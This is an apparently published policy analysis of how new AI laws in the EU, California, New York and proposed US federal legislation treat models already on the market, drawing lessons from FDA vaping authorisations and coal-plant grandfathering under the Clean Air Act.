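The vaping dispute comes closest to AI testing because it concerns the evidence a company needs to show that its product is acceptable. Since 2009, makers of new tobacco products have needed authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. In 2016, the agency extended this requirement to e-cigarettes and their liquids (Hull, Clissold and colleagues, 2025, *FDA’s Vape Ban Hits the Right Note*). Many of these products were already on sale, and the agency mostly let them stay on sale while the makers prepared their applications. This was a grace period in practice, but it depended on the agency's choice not to enforce the law.

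FDA guidance indicated that applicants would not generally need to run long-term studies, but it left room to decide otherwise for particular products. Makers of flavoured liquids applied on that understanding, and in 2021 the agency rejected their applications. It wanted strong evidence, such as a randomised trial or a study that followed users over time, that flavoured products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did, and that this benefit outweighed the risk that flavours would attract young people.

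The companies argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they had submitted their applications. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed and called the agency's conduct a "surprise switcheroo". In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*.

American agencies may change their position if they acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and take account of serious reliance on the old position. The companies failed before reaching that test, because the justices did not accept that the FDA had taken a firm position on the scientific evidence. According to the National Law Review, the Fifth Circuit's mistake was to read ambiguous, heavily caveated guidance as definitive. The justices also rejected the idea that companies could rely on the agency's past leniency. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds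 FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) highlights their view that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest".

The one complaint that survived was that the FDA had told applicants their plans for keeping products away from children would matter, and then did not read those plans. The justices sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether this had affected the outcome. By then, the companies had waited three and a half years since the rejections. Hall, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, notes that people often complain that the FDA cannot change its position midstream, and thinks this judgment makes the answer to that complaint clearer.

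The presumption against retroactive rules did not help the companies either, because the FDA was deciding whether they could sell products in future. This is like refusing permission to the casino builder in *Landgraf*.

An AI regulator could easily face a similar dispute. Suppose it says in guidance that automated question-and-answer tests will usually be enough to show that a model does not help novices make biological weapons, but that it will judge each model on its merits. A year later, researchers discover that these tests miss much of the help models can give, and the regulator asks for trials with human novices. A developer that had paid only for the automated tests would probably lose a legal challenge under the reasoning in *Wages and White Lion*. To protect itself, it would need guidance that stated without qualification which tests were sufficient, for which models and until when.

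The FDA's assurance was weak mainly because its wording was vague. It was also weak in form, because the agency had never made a binding commitment not to enforce the law against products on the market.

An AI developer could be in a stronger position than the vaping companies, which needed permission and had to prove that their products deserved it. Developers in California and the EU mostly have to test and report, and do not need a licence to release a model. An agency that fined a developer for following its earlier guidance would probably find it harder to defend its decision in court than one that turned down an application. The vaping case was also decided under American law, and EU courts have their own doctrine on when a company may rely on what the Commission has told it.

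### Coal power: an exemption that lasted too long

Under rules that grew out of the Clean Air Act of 1970, new power stations in the United States had to install expensive pollution controls, but existing ones were exempt unless their owners made major modifications. This exemption was the strongest of the four promises in form, because only Congress could have undone it completely, and it never did.

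Regulators seem to have expected the exemption to end gradually as old plants closed or their owners rebuilt them. Power Magazine's *The New Permit for Old Power Plants* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assumed this would take 15 to 25 years. By the 1990s dozens of exempt plants were still running, and the EPA came to believe that their owners were rebuilding them piece by piece and calling the work maintenance. The agency began suing owners, and many of the lawsuits ended in settlements.

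The disputes were about what counts as a "modification". The Act defines it as any physical change that increases a plant's emissions, but the EPA's regulations exclude routine maintenance, repair and replacement. In 1990 a federal appeals court agreed with the EPA that a Wisconsin utility's plan to replace major components and keep an ageing plant running long past its expected retirement went beyond routine work. In 2003 the EPA issued a rule that let owners treat a replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20 per cent of the value of the whole unit. Another appeals court struck this down in 2006, because Congress had written "any physical change".

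Even then, someone had to decide what counted as an increase in emissions. Suppose a boiler emits 2 tonnes of sulphur dioxide an hour and runs for 5,000 hours a year. If its owner replaces some worn tubes, it may break down less often and run for 6,500 hours. The hourly rate stays the same, but the annual total rises from 10,000 tonnes to 13,000. Duke Energy argued that the law required counting only the hourly rate. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2007, some 37 years after the Act. No government agency had broken a promise in these cases, but the two sides had never agreed on what the promise covered.

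*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) compared boilers using a new dataset of each state's sulphur dioxide rules and found that the exemption made an old boiler 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, less likely to retire in a given year. That implies a yearly retirement rate of about 4 per cent without the exemption and 1.6 per cent with it. If those rates stayed constant, 44 of every 100 boilers would still be running after 20 years without the exemption, and 72 with it.

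Owners also ran exempt boilers for about 1,150 more hours a year, or roughly 48 days. The researchers estimate that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion of harm a year, a figure they call conservative and back-of-the-envelope. An earlier version of the study, *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), found that the effect was still strong 30 years after the rules began.

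Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the study, has long criticised the exemption. In Environmental Law Reporter's *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a debate about the book he wrote with Jack Lienke, the two describe the exemption as a political compromise that discouraged utilities from updating old plants or building new ones. His views are a reason to look closely at the study's methods, but it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and Shavell's and Kaplow's arguments about grandfathering imply a result in the same direction.

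The evidence on repairs is weaker. Shavell's model predicts that owners will avoid useful improvements that might end an exemption. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that the risk of enforcement reduced investment in old coal plants, but no discernible effect on their operating costs or fuel efficiency. The owners may therefore have put off work that did not matter much.

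This assurance was highly credible to the owners because it was set in statute and affected companies had strong reasons to defend it. Its wording was unclear only about when a repair became a modification. AI rules have the same weakness wherever a large enough update ends an exemption. A regulator that measured updates by training computation could miss a small one that makes a model much more capable, much as Duke's hourly rate would have missed the extra hours of operation.

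An exemption for an AI model should be shorter-lived in practice than one for a power station, because a boiler can earn money for decades, whereas providers often retire a model within a few years when customers want a better one. However, a power station can burn only so much coal, while a developer can serve an old model to many more people by adding computers, and anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can keep using it after the developer stops. Regulators can also measure a power station's emissions much more easily than a model's capabilities.

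Congress could have avoided much of the damage by giving the exemption an end date instead of leaving the EPA to expect one. A fixed period, such as the two years the EU allows for older general-purpose models, keeps the promise to existing owners and gives them no reason to keep an old product in use for its legal status after the period ends.

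## What has the European Union promised about AI already on the market?

The European Union has given providers of older AI products extra time or an exemption, depending on the product. These assurances are in Article 111 of the AI Act, part of which legislators have already rewritten. They did so in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. The article now works like this:

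| Older product | Must reach the EU market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in products with their own EU safety laws, such as toys | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
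| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The date for their type, as above | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Had to mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

A separate paragraph gives AI components of the EU's large border, asylum and police databases until the end of 2030 to comply. The exemption for high-risk systems doesn't cover practices that the Act bans.

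### Two years for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have two more years to meet them. Under paragraph 109 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this extra time covers an older model's entire lifecycle, so the provider's later updates do not normally end it.

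This settled an open question. Five days before the guidelines appeared, Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covers AI regulation, told Jahangir (2025), in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, that it was unclear whether an updated or fine-tuned model would keep its grace period.

Both versions of the invented model from the first section, released on 15 July 2025 and heavily updated in February 2026, would have until August 2027 to comply. If the model had been released three weeks later, on 5 August 2025, the duties would have applied to both versions from the start. The practical difference is less than two years, because the Commission had no power to enforce these duties before 2 August 2026.

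How much this matters to the public depends on the model. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. If both exceed that threshold, an advanced model released in July 2025 can stay on the market until August 2027 without the evaluations that the Act requires for a weaker model released in September 2025.

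### No retraining, if the provider explains why

Paragraph 111 contains the most specific promise in the guidelines. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn data, meaning adjust them so that they behave as if they had never seen it, if:

- doing so is impossible for something the provider did in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is unavailable; or
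- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its summary of the training data.

Both of those documents concern training data, so a provider could hardly use the paragraph to justify skipping a safety evaluation. The Commission's approach roughly matches Shavell's argument about durable precautions. It is lenient about past training choices, which are expensive to reverse, but providers must still test their models by August 2027.

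The conditions are loose, though, because the Commission doesn't say how large a burden must be to count as disproportionate, and the provider makes the first judgement about its own case. A developer that kept poor records of its training data may also qualify more easily than one with good records, because missing information counts as a reason not to retrain.

### Models that were still in training

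The EU promised much less to developers with unreleased models. Its cut-off depends on release, so a model that finished training in June 2025 but went on sale in September counts as new. Paragraph 113 covers providers that, as of 2 August 2025, had trained a model, were training one or planned to. Those that expected difficulty complying were to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how and when they would comply. Providers whose models had systemic risk were also expected to notify the Commission within two weeks of 2 August.

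The European Commission offered these providers some softer assurances. It promised to give "particular consideration" to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk, so that they could release one on time. It also planned to take into account that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may at first be inconsistent. But the relief from retraining in paragraph 111 covers only models released before the cut-off. A developer that had finished training a model in June could not change its training data. In the guidelines, the Commission offered such developers help with complying but did not say they could leave their models as they were.

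### A grace period for companies that signed the code

The European Commission gave another assurance to companies that signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary and sets out ways to meet the Act's duties. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance.

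In its questions and answers about the code, the European Commission says that if signatories do not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office will treat them as acting in good faith during the first year and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Commission says it will enforce all the duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *What a grace period for AI companies means under the EU code*, reported on 22 July that the Commission had at first denied any such grace period existed. Internal documents and private meetings showed that it was using the offer to attract signatures. In the interview with Jahangir, he said that officials had proposed it privately to developers and admitted it only after press reports.

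Regnier's statement on 4 July that there was no grace period can be reconciled with the offer, because he was talking about the legal deadlines and the AI Office promised only to enforce them leniently. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls this an informally recognised grace period of one year. But a company that relied on the press conference would have known less than one that had met officials privately, and nobody outside those meetings could have checked what officials had promised.

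The Commission could not fine anyone during that year, so the offer's value lay in what might happen afterwards. Bertuzzi pointed out that the Commission could spend the year requesting information and building a case against a company, then open a full investigation as soon as its powers began. The offer gave signatories some protection against this, and Bertuzzi thinks it might have helped persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to sign.

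A company that signed therefore gave something in return, as Glendale did when it took over the failing bank in Florida, but the bargain is much looser than Glendale's. In a second set of answers, about signing the code, the European Commission says that a signatory may withdraw at any time. The Commission also offers weaker leniency there, saying that the AI Office "will not necessarily consider" late signatories to have broken their commitments and promising nothing about violations of the Act itself. A company that had read only this page would have had little to rely on. The stronger wording was already public by 16 July 2025, when Verfassungsblog quoted it, and it was still in the Commission's other set of answers after their update on 20 July 2026.

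### How the high-risk rules moved

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules themselves for high-risk systems. The duties for listed uses such as hiring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products with their own safety laws moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council explained the delay in recital 40, part of the law's introductory text. The technical standards that let a company show it complies were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the rules. Keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. Bertuzzi had described the same problems a year earlier, noting that the Act allowed two years for standards that normally take up to four and that almost no member state was ready to appoint its authorities on time. The timetable therefore failed largely because public bodies and standard-setters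 missed their own deadlines.

Another postponement is possible. Companies and other interested groups negotiate the standards voluntarily, and Bertuzzi doubted that they would agree without a deadline. He wondered whether a delay would only lead to the same situation later. Under Recital 40, the Commission is to have the supporting documents ready in time to avoid further delays. By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment because she thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and the EU has only given itself more time.

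The delay also enlarged the exemption for older systems. Article 111 had exempted high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026, and the amended version exempts those on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply. A hiring system launched in spring 2027 would have had to comply with those rules under the original law, but it is now exempt from them unless its design changes significantly.

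Legislators could have postponed the duties but kept August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption. The hiring system launched in spring 2027 would then have had to comply from December 2027. This would have avoided the problem Kaplow identified, that delays let new investments escape a rule along with old ones. But the system's provider would have had to design it before the standards were ready, and might have had to rebuild it once they appeared.

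### One sale protects the whole product line

Under Recital 39, a provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Without this passage, a court might have limited the exemption to units sold before the cut-off.

If a company sells a hiring system to one employer on 30 November 2027, recital 39 lets it sell the same system to a thousand more in 2028 and 2029 without the checks that the Act requires of a rival whose first sale is on 3 December 2027. The rule seems to be written for physical products, since it refers to individual units. For software that customers use over the internet, the first customer would probably count as the first unit.

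Recitals, the introductory part of a law, guide judges in interpreting it but don't create rules of their own. The new Article 111 refers only to systems on the market before the date and does not mention types or models. A provider that plans to sell for years under the exemption is therefore relying on an interpretation in the recitals. A court would probably follow that interpretation, but none has tested it yet.

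Recital 39 is also not entirely clear about whether small changes end the exemption. In one sentence the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", but in another only a "significant change" ends it. The Article itself refers to significant changes, so small ones should not end it. A separate problem is how anyone outside the company would recognise a significant change.

### The loophole objection

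In April 2026, while legislators were still negotiating, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported three critics' objections to the exemption. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it a "loophole". Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, pointed out that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken, of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, expected a large share of the high-risk systems on the market by then never to have to comply.

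Lagodinsky and Vranken also feared a race to market. Lagodinsky expected the incentive to be strongest for the riskiest systems, because they are the most heavily regulated and their providers gain the most from launching early. Shavell described this kind of rush before a cut-off date, and recital 39 makes it easier because one early sale is enough to qualify.

Legislators kept the exemption, justifying it in the final text as giving providers enough time and making clear which rules apply to systems already on sale. These are good reasons for a transition period, but they don't explain why the exemption for private users has no end date. Legislators evidently thought an end date was workable for public authorities' systems, which the Act gives until August 2030.

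The race to market may be smaller than critics fear. Bertuzzi doubted that product teams at international technology companies pay much attention to grace periods. He thought they release products when they are ready and leave the lawyers to work out the consequences. But he was speaking about general-purpose models in 2025, and a small firm that sells only hiring software might be more sensitive to the cost of complying. Neither he nor the critics have offered figures.

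Exempt systems also remain subject to other laws, including the EU's data protection rules. An old hiring system will probably lose customers faster than an old coal plant did. But the exemption could make providers delay a redesign that would reduce bias, as Shavell's model predicts.

### What happened on 2 December 2026

The first deadline in Article 111 has passed. Since August 2026, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers of systems already on the market had four extra months, which legislators thought would let them adapt without disrupting the market.

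The period ended on 2 December 2026, and the duty now applies to every such provider in the EU market, as Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) reported the next day. Legislators extended the high-risk dates but not this period.

Hamit (2026) explains in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that the exemption covered only the machine-readable marks. Other duties, such as labelling deepfakes, applied to both old and new systems from August. Nobody has to go back and label content made before 2 August 2026. Older generators could lawfully produce unmarked material until December, so a missing mark on an image from that autumn does not show that a person made it or that a provider broke the law.

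Checking compliance is harder for text than for images. A common method makes a model slightly more likely to choose certain words, creating a statistical pattern that a program with the right key can detect. According to Infostart, the pattern largely disappears if someone rewrites the text, translates it to another language and back, or runs it through another model. An essay without the pattern is therefore weak evidence that an older chatbot's provider failed to comply.

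Two new bans began on the same day, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and the other on those that generate child sexual abuse material. The amendment gave older systems no exemption. A general image generator is banned if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks adequate safeguards, according to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by the Irish law firm William Fry. Providers had about four months between the amendment taking effect and the start of the bans. On the first day, the Commission used a different law to ask Google, Apple and Meta about apps of this kind on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

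Article 111 is not a general promise to leave older AI alone. Legislators were willing to impose an urgent new rule on existing products almost at once, even while giving high-risk systems more time.

### Can a provider rely on guidance?

Most of the detail on older models is in the European Commission's guidelines rather than in the AI Act itself. The Commission says that the guidelines do not bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (paragraph 9). It also reserves the right to amend or withdraw them (paragraph 116). But it says it will base its enforcement on them, so providers have good reason to follow them.

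EU law protects some people who rely on what an authority has told them, under the principle of the protection of legitimate expectations. When the firm Deloitte challenged a Commission decision, the court held that nobody can claim this protection without "precise assurances" from the administration. Lexnet's *Nordic Procurement Enforcement* quotes this passage.

The main judgment on published guidelines is the European Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), about a cartel in pipes for district heating. The Commission published a new method for calculating fines in 1998 and applied it to companies that had broken the law earlier. The companies argued that this was retroactive and that they had been entitled to expect the old method. The Court rejected both arguments, holding that companies cannot expect an authority to keep a policy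 it has discretion to change, and that these companies should have foreseen that fines might rise.

Some of them had also cooperated with the Commission under a notice that offered lower fines in return. The judges held that these companies could rely on the percentage reduction in the notice, but not on the method for calculating the fine to which it applied. Suppose the Commission had promised a 30 per cent cut, and the new method raised the starting figure from €10 million to €20 million. A company would pay €14 million instead of €7 million and would have no grounds for complaint, because the Commission had kept its promise.

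The judgment also helps companies. When the Commission publishes guidelines that apply to outsiders, it limits its own discretion. If it departs from them in a particular case, a court may find that it has breached equal treatment or legitimate expectations. According to Smulders (2009), judges in later cases described such guidelines as rules of practice that, unlike rules of law, do not always bind the administration.

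These principles suggest that a provider can rely fairly safely on the guidelines while they remain in force. Suppose the provider of a 2024 model decides not to retrain it, explains in its training summary why retrieving the data would be a disproportionate burden, and is then fined by the Commission for not retraining. The provider could point to a published rule addressed to companies like it. Its case would be stronger than that of the American vaping companies, whose guidance had too many caveats to count as a firm commitment. The Commission could still argue that the burden was not disproportionate, or point to its statement that every case needs its own assessment.

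The provider has much less protection against a change for the future. If the Commission withdrew paragraph 111 in 2027 and gave providers a year to retrain, the provider could hardly claim surprise, because it had been warned in paragraph 116. It is uncertain whether the Commission could also fine the provider for the years before the withdrawal. In *Dansk Rørindustri* the companies' conduct was already illegal and only the size of the fine changed, whereas a provider that had followed paragraph 111 would be punished for something the Commission had said was acceptable. The European Court of Justice accepted that the ban on retroactive punishment can prevent an authority from applying a new interpretation to earlier conduct if nobody could reasonably have foreseen that interpretation. This would probably protect the provider for the earlier period, though paragraph 116 would weaken its case.

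The other assurances are less precise. The promise not to "reproach" signatories of the code is fairly specific and has clear dates, but it protects only companies that were late in carrying out their commitments, not those that ignored them. The offer of "particular consideration" for newcomers is too vague for a company to enforce.

Companies have even less protection against a change in the Act itself. In a dispute about subsidies for skimmed milk in animal feed, the European Court of Justice (2003) held that a company can invoke legitimate expectations against EU legislation only if the EU itself created the situation that gave rise to them. A provider whose two years were cut short could argue that Article 111 had created such a situation, but the judges would have to weigh that argument against lawmakers' freedom to change policy. A provider would find it much harder to argue that the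 EU had promised never to add a new ban.

### What a code of practice is worth

In recital 41 of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council also clarify that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. Official standards do create such a presumption, which means that an authority starts by assuming that a company following the standard also complies with the law. A company that follows a code has good evidence of compliance, and the Commission will focus on checking whether it keeps to the code. But the Commission could still conclude that the company has broken the Act.

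A second code, on marking AI-generated content, doesn't require providers to watermark texts shorter than 200 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. The law firm William Fry notes that the Act contains no exception for short texts. A provider that leaves them unmarked is therefore relying on the code alone, although the Commission and the AI Board have approved the code as an adequate way to comply.

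The July 2025 guidelines said that the Commission could give a code general validity across the EU by a formal legal act, which would have made the code stronger. A year later, the amendment also removed that option because legislators considered it unnecessary, so that paragraph of the guidelines is now out of date.

None of these assurances protects a provider from anyone other than the regulator. The European Commission states that its guidelines cover only the AI Act, not other EU laws such as those on liability. A provider may therefore be allowed under the Act to leave an old model unchanged and still be sued by an author whose books it used in training. To qualify for the exemption, the provider has to admit the gap publicly, which could help the author. Bertuzzi observed that rights holders struggle to prove that developers used their work, and that some in the United States were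 also watching for the training summaries, which they could use to bring lawsuits there.

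## Do American AI laws reach models released before them?

California's and New York's laws on the most capable models apply to older models mainly by regulating the companies that built them. Unlike the EU's AI Act, which covers earlier models in Article 111, California's SB 53 has no cut-off date, grace period or exemption for them, so its effect on a model released in 2025 depends on the wording of each duty.

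SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It covers "frontier models", broadly capable models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whatever their release date. AGORA's copy of the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. The law therefore covers a company that trained one in 2024, even if it never trains another. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

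### Duties on the company and duties at release

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers its frontier models, and this duty is not limited to new ones. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer loses control of a model in 2026 and the model injures someone, the developer must report the incident even if it released the model in 2025.

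A transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A model that finished training in 2025 but reached its first customers in February 2026 needs a report, while one that was on sale throughout 2025 and has not changed does not.

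Another California law, AB 2013, reaches further back. It requires developers to publish information about their training data and, according to CalMatters' summary, covers generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022. Developers had until 1 January 2026 to comply. Legislators therefore knew how to require documents for existing products, and a court would probably treat the lack of such a requirement in SB 53 as deliberate.

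Suppose a company gives a model to a few paying customers in November 2025 and opens it to everyone in March 2026. The model may already count as deployed in November because those customers are third parties. If so, the March launch might need no report. Updates to a model can also be unclear cases. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that SB 53 does not define which changes require new disclosures.

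The company-wide duties may also do little for an older model, because SB 53 does not prescribe any particular test or require developers to give assurances about older models. A company could probably write that it assesses models only before release, and comply without ever retesting its 2025 model. If it instead promised to retest every model once a year, it would be legally bound to retest the 2025 model too.

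A company can also become subject to these duties after it releases a model. If its revenue first passes $500 million in 2026, it becomes a large developer in 2027, and its framework must then cover models it released when it was smaller.

### Thirty days to justify a change

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to justify any material modification within 30 days. The duty to justify changes is the law's main protection against a company quietly weakening the rules for models already in use.

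The protection has gaps. SB 53 does not define "material", so the company first decides whether a change qualifies. The public may also learn of a change only after the developer has acted on it. A developer could raise a capability threshold on 1 May, release a model under the new threshold on 5 May and publish its reasons on 31 May. The new model's transparency report might reveal the change earlier, because it must summarise assessments made under the framework. But if the developer used the higher threshold to remove safeguards from a 2025 model, it might not have to publish such a report. It would still have to publish a justification for changing its framework, but no official has to approve the reasons, and they need not mention older models.

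A company may also have more than one set of rules. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its older safety policy. The duty to justify changes applies to the framework that a company publishes to meet the law, so it probably would not cover an assurance about older models that appears only in a voluntary document.

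### New York's law from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act changed substantially after Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. Before signing, she had agreed with legislators that they would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

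The amendments also changed which models the law covers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original version applied only to models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of computing. The final version adopts California's definition, which has no cost test. An unchanged model that used enough computation but cost $60 million was therefore outside the law in December and covered by it in March.

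Like California, New York puts the most significant duties on large developers, who must publish a framework and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The word "operating" suggests that the law covers an older model still in use there in January 2027. Legislators replaced much of the original text with California's, so the duty to report on a particular model probably depends, as in California, on a new release or a substantial modification.

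On that reading, the two laws treat a large developer's models as follows, if each model exceeds the computing threshold:

| Model | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2025 and unchanged | The company's framework must cover it, but it needs no transparency report | Probably the same |
| The same model, substantially modified in 2026 | The framework must cover it, and the modified version needs a report | The framework must probably cover it, but the update came too early to need a report |
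| New model released in 2027 | The framework must cover it, and it needs a report | The same |

New York's treatment of older models could change more easily than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, so it may be able to add duties for older models without a vote in the legislature. California's Department of Technology must recommend new definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but legislators are free to ignore them. The department must consider how well a company can tell, before it begins training a model, whether the law will apply, which helps developers plan.

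### How long a president's rule lasts

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government about their training of the most powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. Until officials chose another threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure California later adopted. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the federal reporting duty may have ended while some developers were still training large models.

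Federal policy shifted again in 2026. In May, the administration was considering a rule requiring government clearance before the release of certain models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The order Trump issued in June asked only for voluntary access to models, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New* reported, so a company that had delayed a release in May to prepare for clearance would have done so unnecessarily.

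### Attempts to override the states

A state statute is harder to undo than a presidential order, but Congress can override (preempt) it. By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A federal agency could therefore exempt one company from part of the law through a contract.

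By late 2026 nobody had overridden either state's law, despite more than a year of attempts:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).
- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".
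- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported.
- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

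Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute, but they may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought over it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements. A state can therefore withdraw its rules while the argument about federal power is unresolved.

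The most serious threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Although the clause says "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are already law, among the statutes it targets.

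On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the clause so that state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may act faster than Congress.

An override could leave older models without rules for a time. Under the July bill, large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. If the override took effect at once, California could not enforce its own framework duty during that year. An override could also be temporary. The broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI, with the freeze ending after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's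 *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If the freeze ended, someone would have to decide how the revived state laws applied to models released during it.

### What federal proposals offer earlier models

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows California's pattern. It would require a large developer's framework to cover each of its frontier models, but would require a transparency report only for new or substantially modified ones. Trahan's section-by-section summary of the bill lists no transition rule for models already on the market.

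The bill defines "substantial modification" oddly, as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A developer could argue that months of extra training do not count if customers use the model in the same way. Yet the bill's definition of a frontier model treats fine-tuning as a substantial modification. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write criteria, which might settle whether extra training counts.

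The same official could raise the computing threshold, and the bill does include a transition rule for that change. A higher threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would apply only to obligations that arise from then on. Suppose a model used 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the threshold rose to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> on 1 September. The developer would still have to file an incident report that was due in August, but the law would no longer cover the model after the change, even though its abilities were the same. Because the official could only raise the threshold, the transition rule protects the public's claim to overdue reports but does not protect developers from stricter coverage.

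Older models would have no special protection in an emergency. According to Trahan's summary, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could then demand a hearing and go to court.

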